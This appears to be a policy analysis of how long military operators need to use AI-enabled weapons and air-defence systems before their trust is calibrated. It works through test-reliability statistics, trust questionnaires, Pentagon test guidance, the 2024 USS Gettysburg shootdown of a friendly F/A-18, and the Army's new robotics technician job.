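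Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command extensively used the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other data. They also note that AI errors now often look plausible instead of obviously wrong. Practice with a machine that freezes or repeats a question prepares operators poorly for such errors.

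Updates can also make training outdated. If trainees learn that a model confuses two types of vehicle, and the developer then corrects that fault but introduces another, they will watch for the wrong error. Instructors would need to collect new examples and retest operators after each major update.

Researchers could record a current model's real answers, including its mistakes and explanations, and show the same recordings to every trainee. This would keep much of the control that a script provides. Half of the trainees might only hear about the model's weaknesses, while the other half practised finding its errors. Both groups would then work through new recordings, and the researchers would score reliance and correct decisions separately. Trainees could not ask their own questions of a recording, so a later trial would have to use the live model.

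## How the length of an assessment affects what operators believe

Soldiers who try out a new weapon may have only a few days with it. Many will never see it fail in that time, so they may trust it more than they should. A longer trial gives operators a better chance of learning when the system goes wrong.

Armies can also spend too little time testing the operators themselves. A candidate may do well on ten questions by luck, which is less likely on a longer test. Examiners learn more about an operator from a longer test, just as operators learn more about a system by spending more time with it.

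### What a longer test of a person gains

Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to predict how a test's reliability changes with its length. If a test has a reliability of r, and an examiner makes it k times as long by adding comparable questions, the new reliability is:

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.70 raises its reliability to 1.40 ÷ 1.70, or 0.82. Lucky guesses and careless slips tend to even out over more questions, so the score becomes more consistent.

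A more consistent score also predicts later performance slightly better. Random error in the scores weakens their correlation with performance, so predictive validity rises with the square root of reliability. If doubling the test's length raises its reliability from 0.70 to 0.82, a validity of 0.30 would rise to 0.30 × √(0.82 ÷ 0.70), or about 0.33.

| Length of test | Reliability | Predictive validity |
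|---|---:|---:|
| Half | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Double | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Four times | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Ten times | 0.96 | 0.35 |

Even a perfectly reliable version of the test could not have a validity above 0.36, because the test does not measure most of what separates good operators from poor ones. An air force with another hour for testing would do better to test a different ability. If a second test also had a validity of 0.30, and its scores correlated at 0.30 with those of the first, the two together would have a validity of 0.37. Selectors of drone pilots therefore have a reason to add tests of setting priorities and staying alert before they lengthen their existing spatial tests.

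The formula assumes that the added questions work as well as the old ones, which is less likely if candidates get tired. If fatigue added enough random error to lower the reliability of the second half to 0.50, the whole test would have a reliability of 0.74 instead of 0.82, and its validity would rise only to 0.31. If the second half's reliability fell below about 0.44, the total score would be less reliable than the first half alone.

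Tiredness is part of the job for people who will supervise a weapon through a long watch. A 20-minute test in which something happens every few seconds may give very consistent scores and still be a poor measure of how well someone watches a quiet screen in the tenth hour. To measure that, an examiner has to run a long, quiet session and score the early and late parts separately. With a single overall score, a candidate who starts well and then fades could get the same mark as one who is mediocre throughout.

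### How many engagements an operator needs to see

Suppose a weapon system has a 1 per cent chance of making an error in each engagement, independent of the others. The chance that it gets 20 engagements in a row right is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. An operator would have to see 299 engagements to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error.

The last column of the table gives the error rate at which an error-free run of that length would happen only 5 per cent of the time. If the operator has seen no errors, this is a rough upper limit on the system's true error rate.

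| Engagements seen | Chance of seeing no error | Highest plausible error rate after seeing none |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 82% | 14% |
| 50 | 61% | 6% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 299 | 5% | 1% |

After 20 correct engagements, then, the operator cannot rule out that the system is wrong one time in seven.

The 18 per cent of operators who see an error in 20 engagements are also misled, because one error in 20 suggests an error rate of 5 per cent, five times the true figure. A short trial would leave most of the group thinking that the system never fails and the rest greatly overestimating how often it does. The group's average trust could look about right even though almost every operator trusted the system too much or too little.

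Patriot's testing before the 2003 invasion of Iraq covered far less than the system encountered in the war. Yosef Razin of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, and Kristen Alexander of the Pentagon's operational test office describe the tests in *Developing AI Trust* (2024). The tests included a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Coalition aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had not included.

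Even if the computer had correctly classified 500 simulated aircraft, its error rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.6 per cent. At that rate, it would have misclassified about 245 aircraft over the war's 41,000 sorties.

Testers can learn about an error that most operators never see. If an error occurs in 1 per cent of engagements, and 15 operators each take part in 20 different engagements, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them will see it, but about 12 of the 15 will not. The testers should therefore show every operator recordings of the errors that any of them saw.

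Errors are often not independent, so the count of 299 is too optimistic. For example, a radar may mislabel aircraft only when another radar interferes with it. An operator could then see thousands of engagements at a site with one radar and learn nothing about the problem. Operators may therefore learn more from varied conditions than from many similar engagements.

A simulator makes a long trial more practical. In pre-deployment assessments, Patriot crews fought up to four simulated battles a day. At that rate, they would reach 299 engagements in ten days if each battle included seven or eight. But a simulator produces only the errors its designers built into it.

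Operators could also gain experience after a system enters service. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, IDA, 2020) suggests treating a system that is hard to certify like a newly qualified doctor. The military would first let it do only its least risky task, under supervision, while it recorded what it would have done in riskier ones. If operators could review those records, they might see hundreds of its firing decisions before it was allowed to fire. This would work only if somebody later established which decisions were right.

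### Planting failures in a trial

Testers can save time by planting errors. If errors occur naturally in one of every 100 engagements, testers would need about 1,000 engagements to see how an operator handles ten of them. They could plant ten errors in 100 engagements instead. They would also know the right answer each time and could give every operator the same errors, which makes the scores easier to compare.

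Operators who see errors at ten times the true rate may trust the system too little, as can also happen in training. Razin and Alexander describe contagion, in which a failure in one function lowers people's trust in unrelated functions. For example, an operator who sees the system mislabel an aircraft may stop relying on its accurate missile tracking.

Planted errors can also make operators look more vigilant than they will be in service. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found in 2005 that people searching simulated X-rays of luggage missed about 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. An operator who catches nine out of ten planted errors may therefore catch a smaller share when errors are rare.

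Testers can avoid some of this distortion by letting operators use the system at its natural error rate, and recording what they believe about it, before planting any errors. They could then plant errors to see which ones operators catch, and afterwards tell operators the system's true error rate. Later trust ratings would mainly reflect the planted errors, so testers should not report them as trust in the system itself.

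Choosing which errors to plant is difficult when the system has not yet failed. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts map who controls what and work out how each command could cause harm, for example by coming too late. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes how a team used it before flight-testing an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the usual safety reviews were complete, the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, including ambiguous handovers between the human and the machine, and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Testers could plant a failure based on such a handover instead of waiting for one to happen.

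### How quickly people settle into relying on a machine

People may decide how far to rely on a system long before they have seen enough of it. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) reports an online experiment for IDA that tracked this. Its 294 participants imagined working in a factory that sent bullets to soldiers and empty casings to a warehouse. A program called Helper could sort each item for them. It was right 90 per cent of the time for half of the participants and 60 per cent for the rest. Participants could let Helper sort the item, or press a key and sort it themselves after a one-second delay. After each trial, they saw whether they had earned a point.

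On average, the participants completed 49 of these trials and settled into a steady pattern of reliance by trial 15.4. Forty-three per cent kept to one pattern from the start, while 12 per cent never settled. If the average of 15.4 includes everyone, the participants who were not steady from the start took about 26 trials on average. Porter and Fealing also cite a 2019 experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which trust and people's estimates of a system's performance levelled off after about 25 trials.

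Operators may settle on the wrong level of reliance. In 15 trials with the better Helper, a participant could expect to see one or two errors. If operators settled just as quickly with a weapon that errs once in 100 engagements, 86 per cent of them would do so before seeing an error. People would probably be more cautious with a real weapon, but they would also get less feedback, because they would not receive a point after each engagement.

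Participants also rated their trust before they used Helper, after these trials, and after a second round. Trust in the 60 per cent Helper fell during the first round, while trust in the 90 per cent Helper stayed about the same. In the second round, participants had to decide whether to hand over four items at a time, and they lost between 1 and 100 points for each mistake. Trust in both versions then fell, although neither had become less accurate. The length of use, the penalties and the loss of control over single items changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them lowered trust.

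Other features of the experiment limit what it can show about soldiers. The participants were online workers who earned one or two dollars. Of the 419 people who began, 120 dropped out, and 63 per cent of the dropouts were in the groups that had read an explanation of how Helper worked. The people who stayed in those groups may have been unusually patient or interested.

Seeing a machine fail does not always make people rely on it less. Razin and Alexander cite research in which people followed a robot's directions during a simulated emergency even though they had seen it make mistakes that could have killed someone. Under stress, people may follow a machine because they have no better plan.

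Brewer and colleagues report that in the Army's 2020 live-fire trial of armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, crews often reached qualifying scores in gunnery but had only low to moderate trust in the vehicles. Even after substantial training, the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to use the new technology. Brewer and colleagues suggest that this was because the technology was unfamiliar and at an early stage. If so, the soldiers' caution may have been sensible, and more hours of training might not have removed it.

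### What the TOAST questionnaire measures

Porter and Fealing measured trust with the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a questionnaire that IDA researchers developed. People rate nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four are about understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five are about performance, such as "The system performs consistently".

Using several statements makes the score more reliable, for the same reason that a longer aptitude test is more reliable. If a single statement had a reliability of 0.40, nine comparable ones would together have a reliability of 0.86. The main finding of the drone-team experiment at Arizona State University lacked this advantage because it rested on a single statement about trusting the pilot.

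Heather Wojton and other IDA researchers published a first validation of TOAST in 2020, which indicated that the scale could detect differences in trust among people connected with the military. In an April 2022 presentation, Porter and Fealing recommended TOAST for any user of any system, including to predict when operators would rely on a system too much or too little.

Their own experiment, which IDA published that July, did not support using TOAST to predict behaviour. TOAST scores at the end had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how participants responded to the penalties. But this was a narrow measure of reliance, because it captured how much more often people sorted by hand as the penalty rose, not how often they did so overall. Someone who trusted Helper completely and someone who never used it would both have shown no change. The result is weak evidence that TOAST is unrelated to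 reliance in general, but it gives testers no reason to assume that the two are related.

TOAST has a more basic limitation for testing operators, because its statements on understanding measure how well people think they understand the system. An operator who has seen 20 perfect engagements can sincerely agree with all nine statements and still be badly wrong about the system. A short trial without errors may make operators more confident without teaching them anything about its faults.

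Testers need questions with right answers to check an operator's mental model. They could ask the operator to estimate how many of the next 100 tracks the system will mislabel, or to predict what it will do with a track that descends fast and sends no identification code. Comparing the answers with what the system does would show whether a longer trial had improved the operator's understanding.

Testers can also observe behaviour, such as how often an operator checks the flight data, overrides a correct label or accepts a wrong one. Razin and Alexander recommend combining questionnaires with behavioural and physical measures, because a questionnaire captures only what people are aware of.

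Researchers have counted more than 60 published trust scales, which vary widely in quality. A short scale suits repeated use during a task, and a longer one suits the gaps between missions. Too many questions tire people and make their answers less useful, whether the questions come in one long questionnaire or a short one repeated many times. This is a problem for anyone tracking trust through a long trial.

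### CaTE's trials with soldiers

The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to develop ways of testing whether people's trust in AI systems is justified. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an Army laboratory in New Jersey collected data from 114 soldiers for CaTE's work on weapons. The systems included armed drones and armed four-legged robots.

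| Event | Soldiers | When they answered trust questionnaires |
|---|---:|---|
| Tabletop wargame | 13 | After each scenario |
| Demonstration of four drones | 10 | After each demonstration |
| Virtual battlefield | 26 | After using the simulated weapons |
| Mock battles over three weeks | 18 | For the 11 drone users, before and after training, then after platoon and company missions |
| Exercise with networked systems | 23 | Before and after training, and after the exercise |
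| Live firing | 24 | Before and after training, and after using the weapon |

The mock battles are the most useful of these for studying exposure, because researchers followed the same soldiers from before their training until after their last mission. The researchers also spent a month with the units. They fitted soldiers with audio recorders and body cameras to record how the soldiers planned missions, used the weapons and discussed the results. On the virtual battlefield, they measured both how much soldiers relied on the weapons and what the soldiers said about them.

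The live firing came closest to an experiment on failure. Researchers assigned 18 soldiers to three groups, and the drone's level of success differed between groups. The event ended when all three drones had broken. Because the armed robot malfunctioned, only four of its six users completed a round of practice. These breakdowns gave the soldiers real experience of failure but left researchers less time to see how trust recovered.

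Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire because they thought existing ones missed what matters in battle. In some questions, soldiers compared the machine with a "battle buddy", for example in providing covering fire or avoiding friendly casualties. But when the researchers analysed which answers went together, the questionnaire did not seem to measure trust clearly. They attributed this partly to confusing questions and to questions that covered two things at once.

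The researchers were still analysing the data when they described the programme, and had not reported how the soldiers' trust changed over time. Only 11 of the soldiers gave ratings throughout the mock battles, and they all served in one platoon, so a single bad mission could have affected them all.

Few military studies have examined exposure, and neither CaTE's events nor Porter and Fealing's experiment randomly assigned people to short or long trials. An army could do this fairly cheaply with recordings. It might randomly assign 90 operators to watch 20, 100 or 300 engagements by the same system, with its natural errors left in, and then ask them to estimate its error rate and predict its response to unfamiliar tracks. Another group could watch 20 engagements and a short film of the known errors. If that group did as well as those who saw 300, the army could save a great deal of time.

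### What the Pentagon asks about operators

According to *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025), military testing has concentrated on the machine's performance and reliability rather than on how well it works with its operators. The Department of Defense tries to correct this in its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, which gives government test teams non-binding advice.

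The Department distinguishes trust, which varies from person to person, from trustworthiness, a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. It wants testers to find out when the system works, when it does not and when its performance is uncertain. They should also check that the displays give operators enough information to understand the system. For Patriot, that would have meant finding out how often a missile symbol was wrong and whether the console helped crews see that it was doubtful.

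The Department considers questionnaires about users' opinions insufficient and asks testers to measure how people and machines perform together. Testers should measure operators' situation awareness, whether each operator knows who is in control, and how well people and machines share information. They should also check whether performance drops when operators are stressed, busy or tired.

The operator's role determines what testers should concentrate on. If the operator has to approve each action, testers should check whether the display supports an informed decision. If the operator only steps in when something goes wrong, testers should check whether the system raises an alarm and whether the operator responds effectively. They also need to test changes from one arrangement to another and what happens if an expected human intervention never comes.

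The guidebook's section on measuring human-machine teams sets no minimum number of engagements or hours of use, so a test team could follow its advice with operators who had seen the system work only 20 times. The Department also suggests judging autonomous systems against the standards trained human operators meet, but the tools for doing so were still in development.

The guidebook doesn't cover software that advises people without taking physical action, so it seems to exclude programs that suggest targets. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI more broadly and includes calibrated trust among the things to test.

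Razin and Alexander argue that operators need enough interaction with an AI system for trust to develop, and that testing the system is not "one and done". Testers also need time with the system to judge whether the operators' trust is justified.

### What a software update does to an earlier assessment

An operator may see enough engagements to understand a system just as its developer changes it. If an operator sees ten engagements a day and the developer updates the software every two weeks, the operator will see 140 engagements with each version. At an error rate of one in 100, the operator has a 24 per cent chance of seeing no errors in a given version. The next update will arrive before the operator reaches the 299 engagements needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error.

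Even an update that makes a system more accurate can leave operators watching for the wrong errors. In a hypothetical example, testers run the old and new software on the same 1,000 recorded tracks:

| Errors in 1,000 tracks | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors that the update corrects | 7 | 0 |
| Errors in both versions | 3 | 3 |
| Errors that the update introduces | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

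Operators have never encountered four of the new version's seven errors, and they may keep doubting the system in the seven cases it now gets right. Their earlier trust ratings would not reflect either problem, because the operators were rating software no longer in use.

Testers could also use the recordings to reassess operators without repeating the whole trial. They could show operators the 11 tracks on which the two versions disagree, explain the changes, and test them on similar tracks mixed with ordinary ones. This method would cover only the differences that appear in the recordings, so testers would have to add recordings as operators reported new errors.

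The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires further testing when a system changes after its first operational test. Testers must check that critical safety features have not got worse and examine any new ways the system can operate. Some changes may require another operational test of the whole system. The passage on retesting is about the system's behaviour and does not mention checking whether operators still understand it, which a careful test team would also do.

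A system can also need reassessment even when nobody has updated it. The enemy may change tactics, or commanders may use the system for a task its designers never intended. Some AI systems could keep learning in service, and the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on autonomous systems that test results would then describe the system only as it was when tested. Such a system might lose its ability to handle rare but important situations, because it would seldom meet them while learning.

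ARLIS (2024), a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, recommends evaluating throughout development how well digital tools support operators' thinking. It also recommends replacing a "test mindset" with a "readiness mindset". For a system that learns, this could mean running the same recordings through it every month. If its answers changed, the unit would brief its operators and test them again before they relied on it.

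## The USS Gettysburg in 2024 and the training of whole teams

Teams need practice together, just as operators need practice with a machine. On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 fighters from its own carrier group over the Red Sea, shooting down one and narrowly missing the other. All four aviators survived. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

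The Gettysburg carried Aegis, as the Vincennes had in 1988. This time, however, the equipment failed to show much of the information that would have identified the jets as friendly, and the people on duty did not know about the fault.

A year later, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) listed three contributing causes: too little training with the rest of the group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for challenging a colleague or superior who seems to be making a mistake, and persisting until they deal with the challenge.

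### The night of the shootdown

The aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships. Gettysburg arrived on 18 December. The cruiser ran the carrier group's air defence, but TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that its crew took no part in planning the group's first strikes on Yemen. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes investigators as finding that members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand the timing of the strikes, how the aircraft would return, or how the Houthis might respond.

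Air Force Times gives the events in Greenwich Mean Time, by which it was still 21 December. Truman launched the strikes at about 5 p.m. Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and aircraft, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The Houthis responded sooner than the group expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. The reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. TWZ reported at the time that the group destroyed two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones in the hours before the shootdown.

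As the jets returned, the watch in Gettysburg's combat information centre was changing over. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage. The radar on the group's early warning aircraft was also malfunctioning. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s then appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the team took them for cruise missiles.

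The cruiser fired at the first jet at about 11.25 p.m. The jet's crew, who had been refuelling other aircraft, saw the launch and assumed that the missile was chasing a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, moments before it hit.

About a minute later, the crew of the second jet saw another missile heading toward them. The pilot accelerated with one hand on the ejection handle, then saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet. Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

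### What a missing reply meant

A friendly jet identified itself to the cruiser mainly by answering the ship's encrypted interrogation, called Mode 5, with its transponder and by broadcasting its position and identity over Link 16. Both systems had been unreliable for weeks. Watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, told investigators that the identification equipment sometimes showed old replies or failed to display Mode 5 replies at all.

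Early in the deployment, long before the shootdown, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's ability to exchange and combine data with the rest of the group, according to a Business Insider report republished by Ubirata Online. But the watchstanders on duty that night did not know the identification system was failing.

This changes what an operator should conclude from a missing reply. Suppose 98 of every 100 friendly jets normally show a reply. A missile never replies, so a missing reply is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault means that only 60 of every 100 friendly jets show a reply, a missing reply is only 2.5 times as likely from a missile. An operator who has not heard about the fault will treat weak evidence as nearly conclusive.

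Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, before the Navy published its findings. He wrote that three kinds of message kept getting stuck in the cruiser's command software: Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports, and identifications based on an aircraft's radar emissions. He said the Navy had rushed the software's delivery and had not told the ship about the faults.

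Aegis had an automatic safeguard against this kind of mistake. By Eyer's account, the system interrogates a target before every launch and will not fire if the target gives a valid Mode 5 reply. But if the reply got stuck in the software, the safeguard would have failed along with the operators' own check.

Eyer relied on unnamed people, but the official findings support part of this account. Investigators listed the identification equipment and the Link 16 position reports among the ship's deficiencies, and a Navy official later said that the identification problem affected other warships too. The public findings offer less support for Eyer's claim that the Navy rushed the software.

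### Who could have stopped the shots

Hodges was responsible for the decision to fire, which investigators called "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy blacked out much of the report, so the public cannot tell who recommended the shots or whether anyone with him argued against them. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* says investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too much on information from the ship's systems.

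A few people outside the cruiser recognised the mistake. At 11.25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the group had identified a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Eyer adds that someone on the carrier announced on the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough for others to notice.

The strike group's battle watch captain, who monitored the fight for the admiral, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators also thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot, but that was a lot to expect, since the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. The watch captain's delay is harder to excuse, because the radio call had already warned of the mistake and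 the cruiser might still have fired at other friendly jets.

Eyer explains that the group used "command by negation", which lets a ship's captain act unless the admiral or the watch captain overrules the decision. This is much like Patriot's automatic mode, with the cruiser's captain in place of the computer.

Investigators judged Hodges against the "totality of information available", although other people had some of that information and did not pass it on. He had also just spent hours under real attack, and there was confusion about whether it was over. Both points count in his favour. But investigators also found that he could have understood and reduced the ship's equipment and training problems beforehand, a criticism that does not depend on hindsight about the two tracks.

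### Certified, but with little practice together

US Navy ships train on their own before a deployment and then practise as a group. Truman's group had planned to sail together for ten days, but a shortage of the tankers that refuel ships at sea cut this to two. A strike group official told investigators that the group had to keep moving down a list of exercises and never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. During the deployment, the cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart.

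Gettysburg was also the first ship to come out of a years-long modernisation, according to the American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025). This may have left its crew with less experience at sea, although the Navy's summary of the investigation does not mention it.

Investigators found that proficiency was "deficient" among both the watchstanders who defended the ship and those who coordinated air defence for the whole group. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that this meant the watchstanders "were not adequately trained or proficient".

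Yet the Navy had certified the group for combat. Investigators wrote that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not provide forceful backup "as expected, trained on, and certified". As Hawley and Mares warned about Patriot crews, passing the required tests does not guarantee that a team can do the job.

Eyer says Gettysburg completed all the required training but performed at a level that the Navy would have failed in the early 2000s. He thinks the Navy certified the ship anyway because it had too few cruisers to send another. A senior Navy official told reporters that fleet commanders certify only ships that have the people, training and equipment for the mission, but also said that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled. The shortage of sailors makes Eyer's account more plausible but does not prove it.

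### How qualified people form an unprepared team

The Navy can test whether an operator can read a display, but an individual test shows much less about whether the operator will learn what a colleague knows. If an operator going off watch knows that the identification system has been failing all evening but does not mention it, even a well-qualified replacement will start work mistaken about the equipment's condition. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" on Gettysburg that Link 16 and the identification system were working properly.

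Adding more people to check the same thing may not help much either. Suppose three operators each notice a wrongly labelled jet 80 per cent of the time. If they work independently and their warnings always get through, the captain will hear from at least one of them in more than 99 per cent of cases. The table shows how far this figure falls if each warning has only a 50 per cent chance of reaching the captain, or if a fault hides the evidence from all three operators in one case out of ten.

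| Do warnings get through? | Can a shared fault hide the evidence? | Chance that the captain hears no warning |
|---|---|---:|
| Always | No | 0.8% |
| Always | Yes, in 10% of cases | 10.7% |
| Half the time | No | 21.6% |
| Half the time | Yes, in 10% of cases | 29.4% |

All three operators are equally skilled in every row. In this example, poor communication does more damage than the equipment fault, and testing the operators one at a time would reveal neither problem.

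Practising together also teaches people what to expect from one another. A cruiser team that has often watched the same air wing return will know roughly when the last jets should land, who reports that they have landed, and how a tanker behaves on its way back. If nobody has reported the tanker's return, the team has reason to doubt that an unknown track near the carrier is a missile. Gettysburg's team had little chance to learn these habits and had not helped to plan that night's flights.

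Cohesion also depends on whether people know whom to call. The carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information, and people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. More drills on the cruiser alone would not have shown which calls between the two ships fail to get through.

### What forceful backup asks of a junior operator

An operator who disagrees with a display has to make sure the captain hears the objection. According to Eyer, one operator on Gettysburg correctly identified the F/A-18 from its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. Saying it aloud would have taken a few seconds and not depended on the software.

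The wording of a warning also matters. A busy captain can do more with "Hold fire, that track gave a Mode 5 reply before the helicopter landed" than with "That might be friendly," because the first includes an action and a reason the label may be wrong. Eyer says that at least one operator did receive a Mode 5 reply from the jet, but that the ship then reduced its radar coverage, and somebody identified the jet as an incoming missile when the ship detected it again.

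If nobody responds, the operator has to repeat the warning and then try someone else who can stop the launch. Even a response may not be enough, since the captain of the Vincennes acknowledged a similar warning but nobody pursued it. A captain should say what he will check, or why he is going to fire anyway.

Speaking up is difficult because the junior operator may be wrong. If the track really is a missile, a delay could kill crew members. Junior operators may also assume that the captain has better information, as the commander of the frigate Sides did when he kept quiet about the airliner in 1988.

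A captain can make this easier by agreeing in advance what will happen when someone objects. For example, any operator with positive evidence that a track is friendly could call "hold fire", and the captain would then check one other source before deciding. There is probably time for a ten-second check if the suspected missile is a minute away, but not if it is 15 seconds away.

Teams can rehearse this by having the captain deliberately make a mistake. An instructor could privately tell the captain to order a shot at a friendly aircraft, then record who notices, how soon they speak and whether they persist. In other exercises, the captain's order would be correct, but a misleading display would give an operator reason to object, so that the team does not learn to oppose every launch.

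### What better training could have changed

Training would probably have helped most before the two jets appeared. A better-prepared team would have told the next watch about the equipment faults, checked which aircraft were still in the air, and identified tracks more carefully after the helicopter landing. Practice with the carrier's staff might also have produced a cease-fire order sooner.

Eyer's claim that the engagement was inevitable once the software faults had combined is hard to accept. In his own account, three people knew or had evidence that the jet was friendly and could have said so more forcefully. The official finding that the group had enough information and time also contradicts him. But these three people may have had only seconds to persuade a captain who thought his ship was under attack, so even a well-trained team might have failed.

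Training could not have repaired the software or the early warning aircraft's radar. It could have taught the crew to distrust a missing reply, but they would still have needed another way to identify the jet. Fatigue after hours of fighting may also have contributed, and practice only partly protects against it.

The lack of practice was partly the result of decisions by commanders above the ship, who cut the group's exercise short, sent the cruiser away from the carrier for weeks, and then put it in charge of air defence in a combat zone. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and proficiency. The two problems made each other worse, because Gettysburg had neither a practised team, which can sometimes work around unreliable equipment, nor reliable equipment, which can protect an inexperienced team from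 some mistakes.

### The Navy's remedies and the friendly-fire cases of 2026

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults, including the identification problem, and had started 15 training initiatives. It had also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to ensure that future training includes the lessons of such mishaps. The admiral who oversaw the investigation wanted dozens of Navy units and commands to receive the report.

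Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, while Eyer says he was not fired. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that Navy officials refused to detail other penalties, but one said they could include revoking a person's watch qualification and making them earn it again. Requalifying makes sense for someone who did not follow procedures, but repeating only an individual test will not show whether the cruiser and the carrier can now work together.

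The money and the number of initiatives show that the Navy took the problem seriously, but they do not show that its crews have become better at catching mistakes. Ceder (2026), in *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*, reported that the Navy's most serious aircraft and ship accidents had reached a ten-year high, but that count covers far more than friendly fire, so it does not settle the question either. A better measure would be how often teams catch planted identification errors in whole-group exercises, compared with before the new training.

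On 4 December 2026, another US aircraft mistakenly targeted an Air Force F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that this followed several Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and US forces, and that it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16. US Central Command was still investigating two days later. As on Gettysburg, the mistake came soon after real attacks, when people had good reason to expect another. But no ship's crew fired at the F-16, so the case is weak evidence about the Navy's new training.

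## The US Army's robotics technicians and recruitment for drone units

Patriot and Aegis crews can spend years with one system, but a soldier who works with small drones may see the software, the radio links and the enemy's jamming all change within a single campaign. In October 2026 the US Army graduated its first ten robotics technicians, whose job is to keep up with these changes and advise commanders on them. That autumn the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, began looking for about 100 drone pilots to test new attack drones.

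The Army is training a few experts, while DIU wants drones that need less expertise.

### Who can become a robotics technician

The Army's code for the robotics technician job is 390A. Lawrence (2026) traces it to 2022 in *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*. Michael Updike, the warrant officer who designed the programme, said that staffs at brigade level and above did not understand how to fit robots into their operations.

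The Army made robotics technician a separate job because it did not want to give Special Forces soldiers another complex skill to master. In Fletcher (2026), *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*, a senior warrant officer says the job could not be "an additional hat" for a member of a Special Forces team. According to Soldier Systems, a trade site, the Army made it a warrant officer post partly because special operations leaders feared losing the expertise of soldiers who had built unusual careers around drones and robots. Warrant officers can usually stay in technical work longer than other officers.

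Applications for the first intake closed on 1 August 2025. Soldier Systems' *US Army Opens Recruiting for Robotics Warrant Officer MOS* lists the conditions. Applicants had to be serving in a special operations unit already but did not need to have passed the Special Forces qualification course. Enlisted soldiers of any rank and occupation could apply, as could qualified officers from any branch and some mid-ranking warrant officers. Applicants needed a Secret clearance and a clean record, and had to meet the usual fitness standard and be able to serve three years in the job after training.

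Task & Purpose reported an earlier plan that would eventually open the job to recruits with no military service. These recruits might know a lot about robots but would struggle to advise a brigade commander. One of the first graduates told Lawrence that a technician has to understand the tactical situation as well as the technology.

Candidates went through a psychological assessment, interviews, several reviews of their records, and a test of basic coding, software and robotics. Updike said the screeners looked for problem-solving ability and familiarity with technology. The graduate Lawrence interviewed had almost two decades of drone experience and still doubted he would get in.

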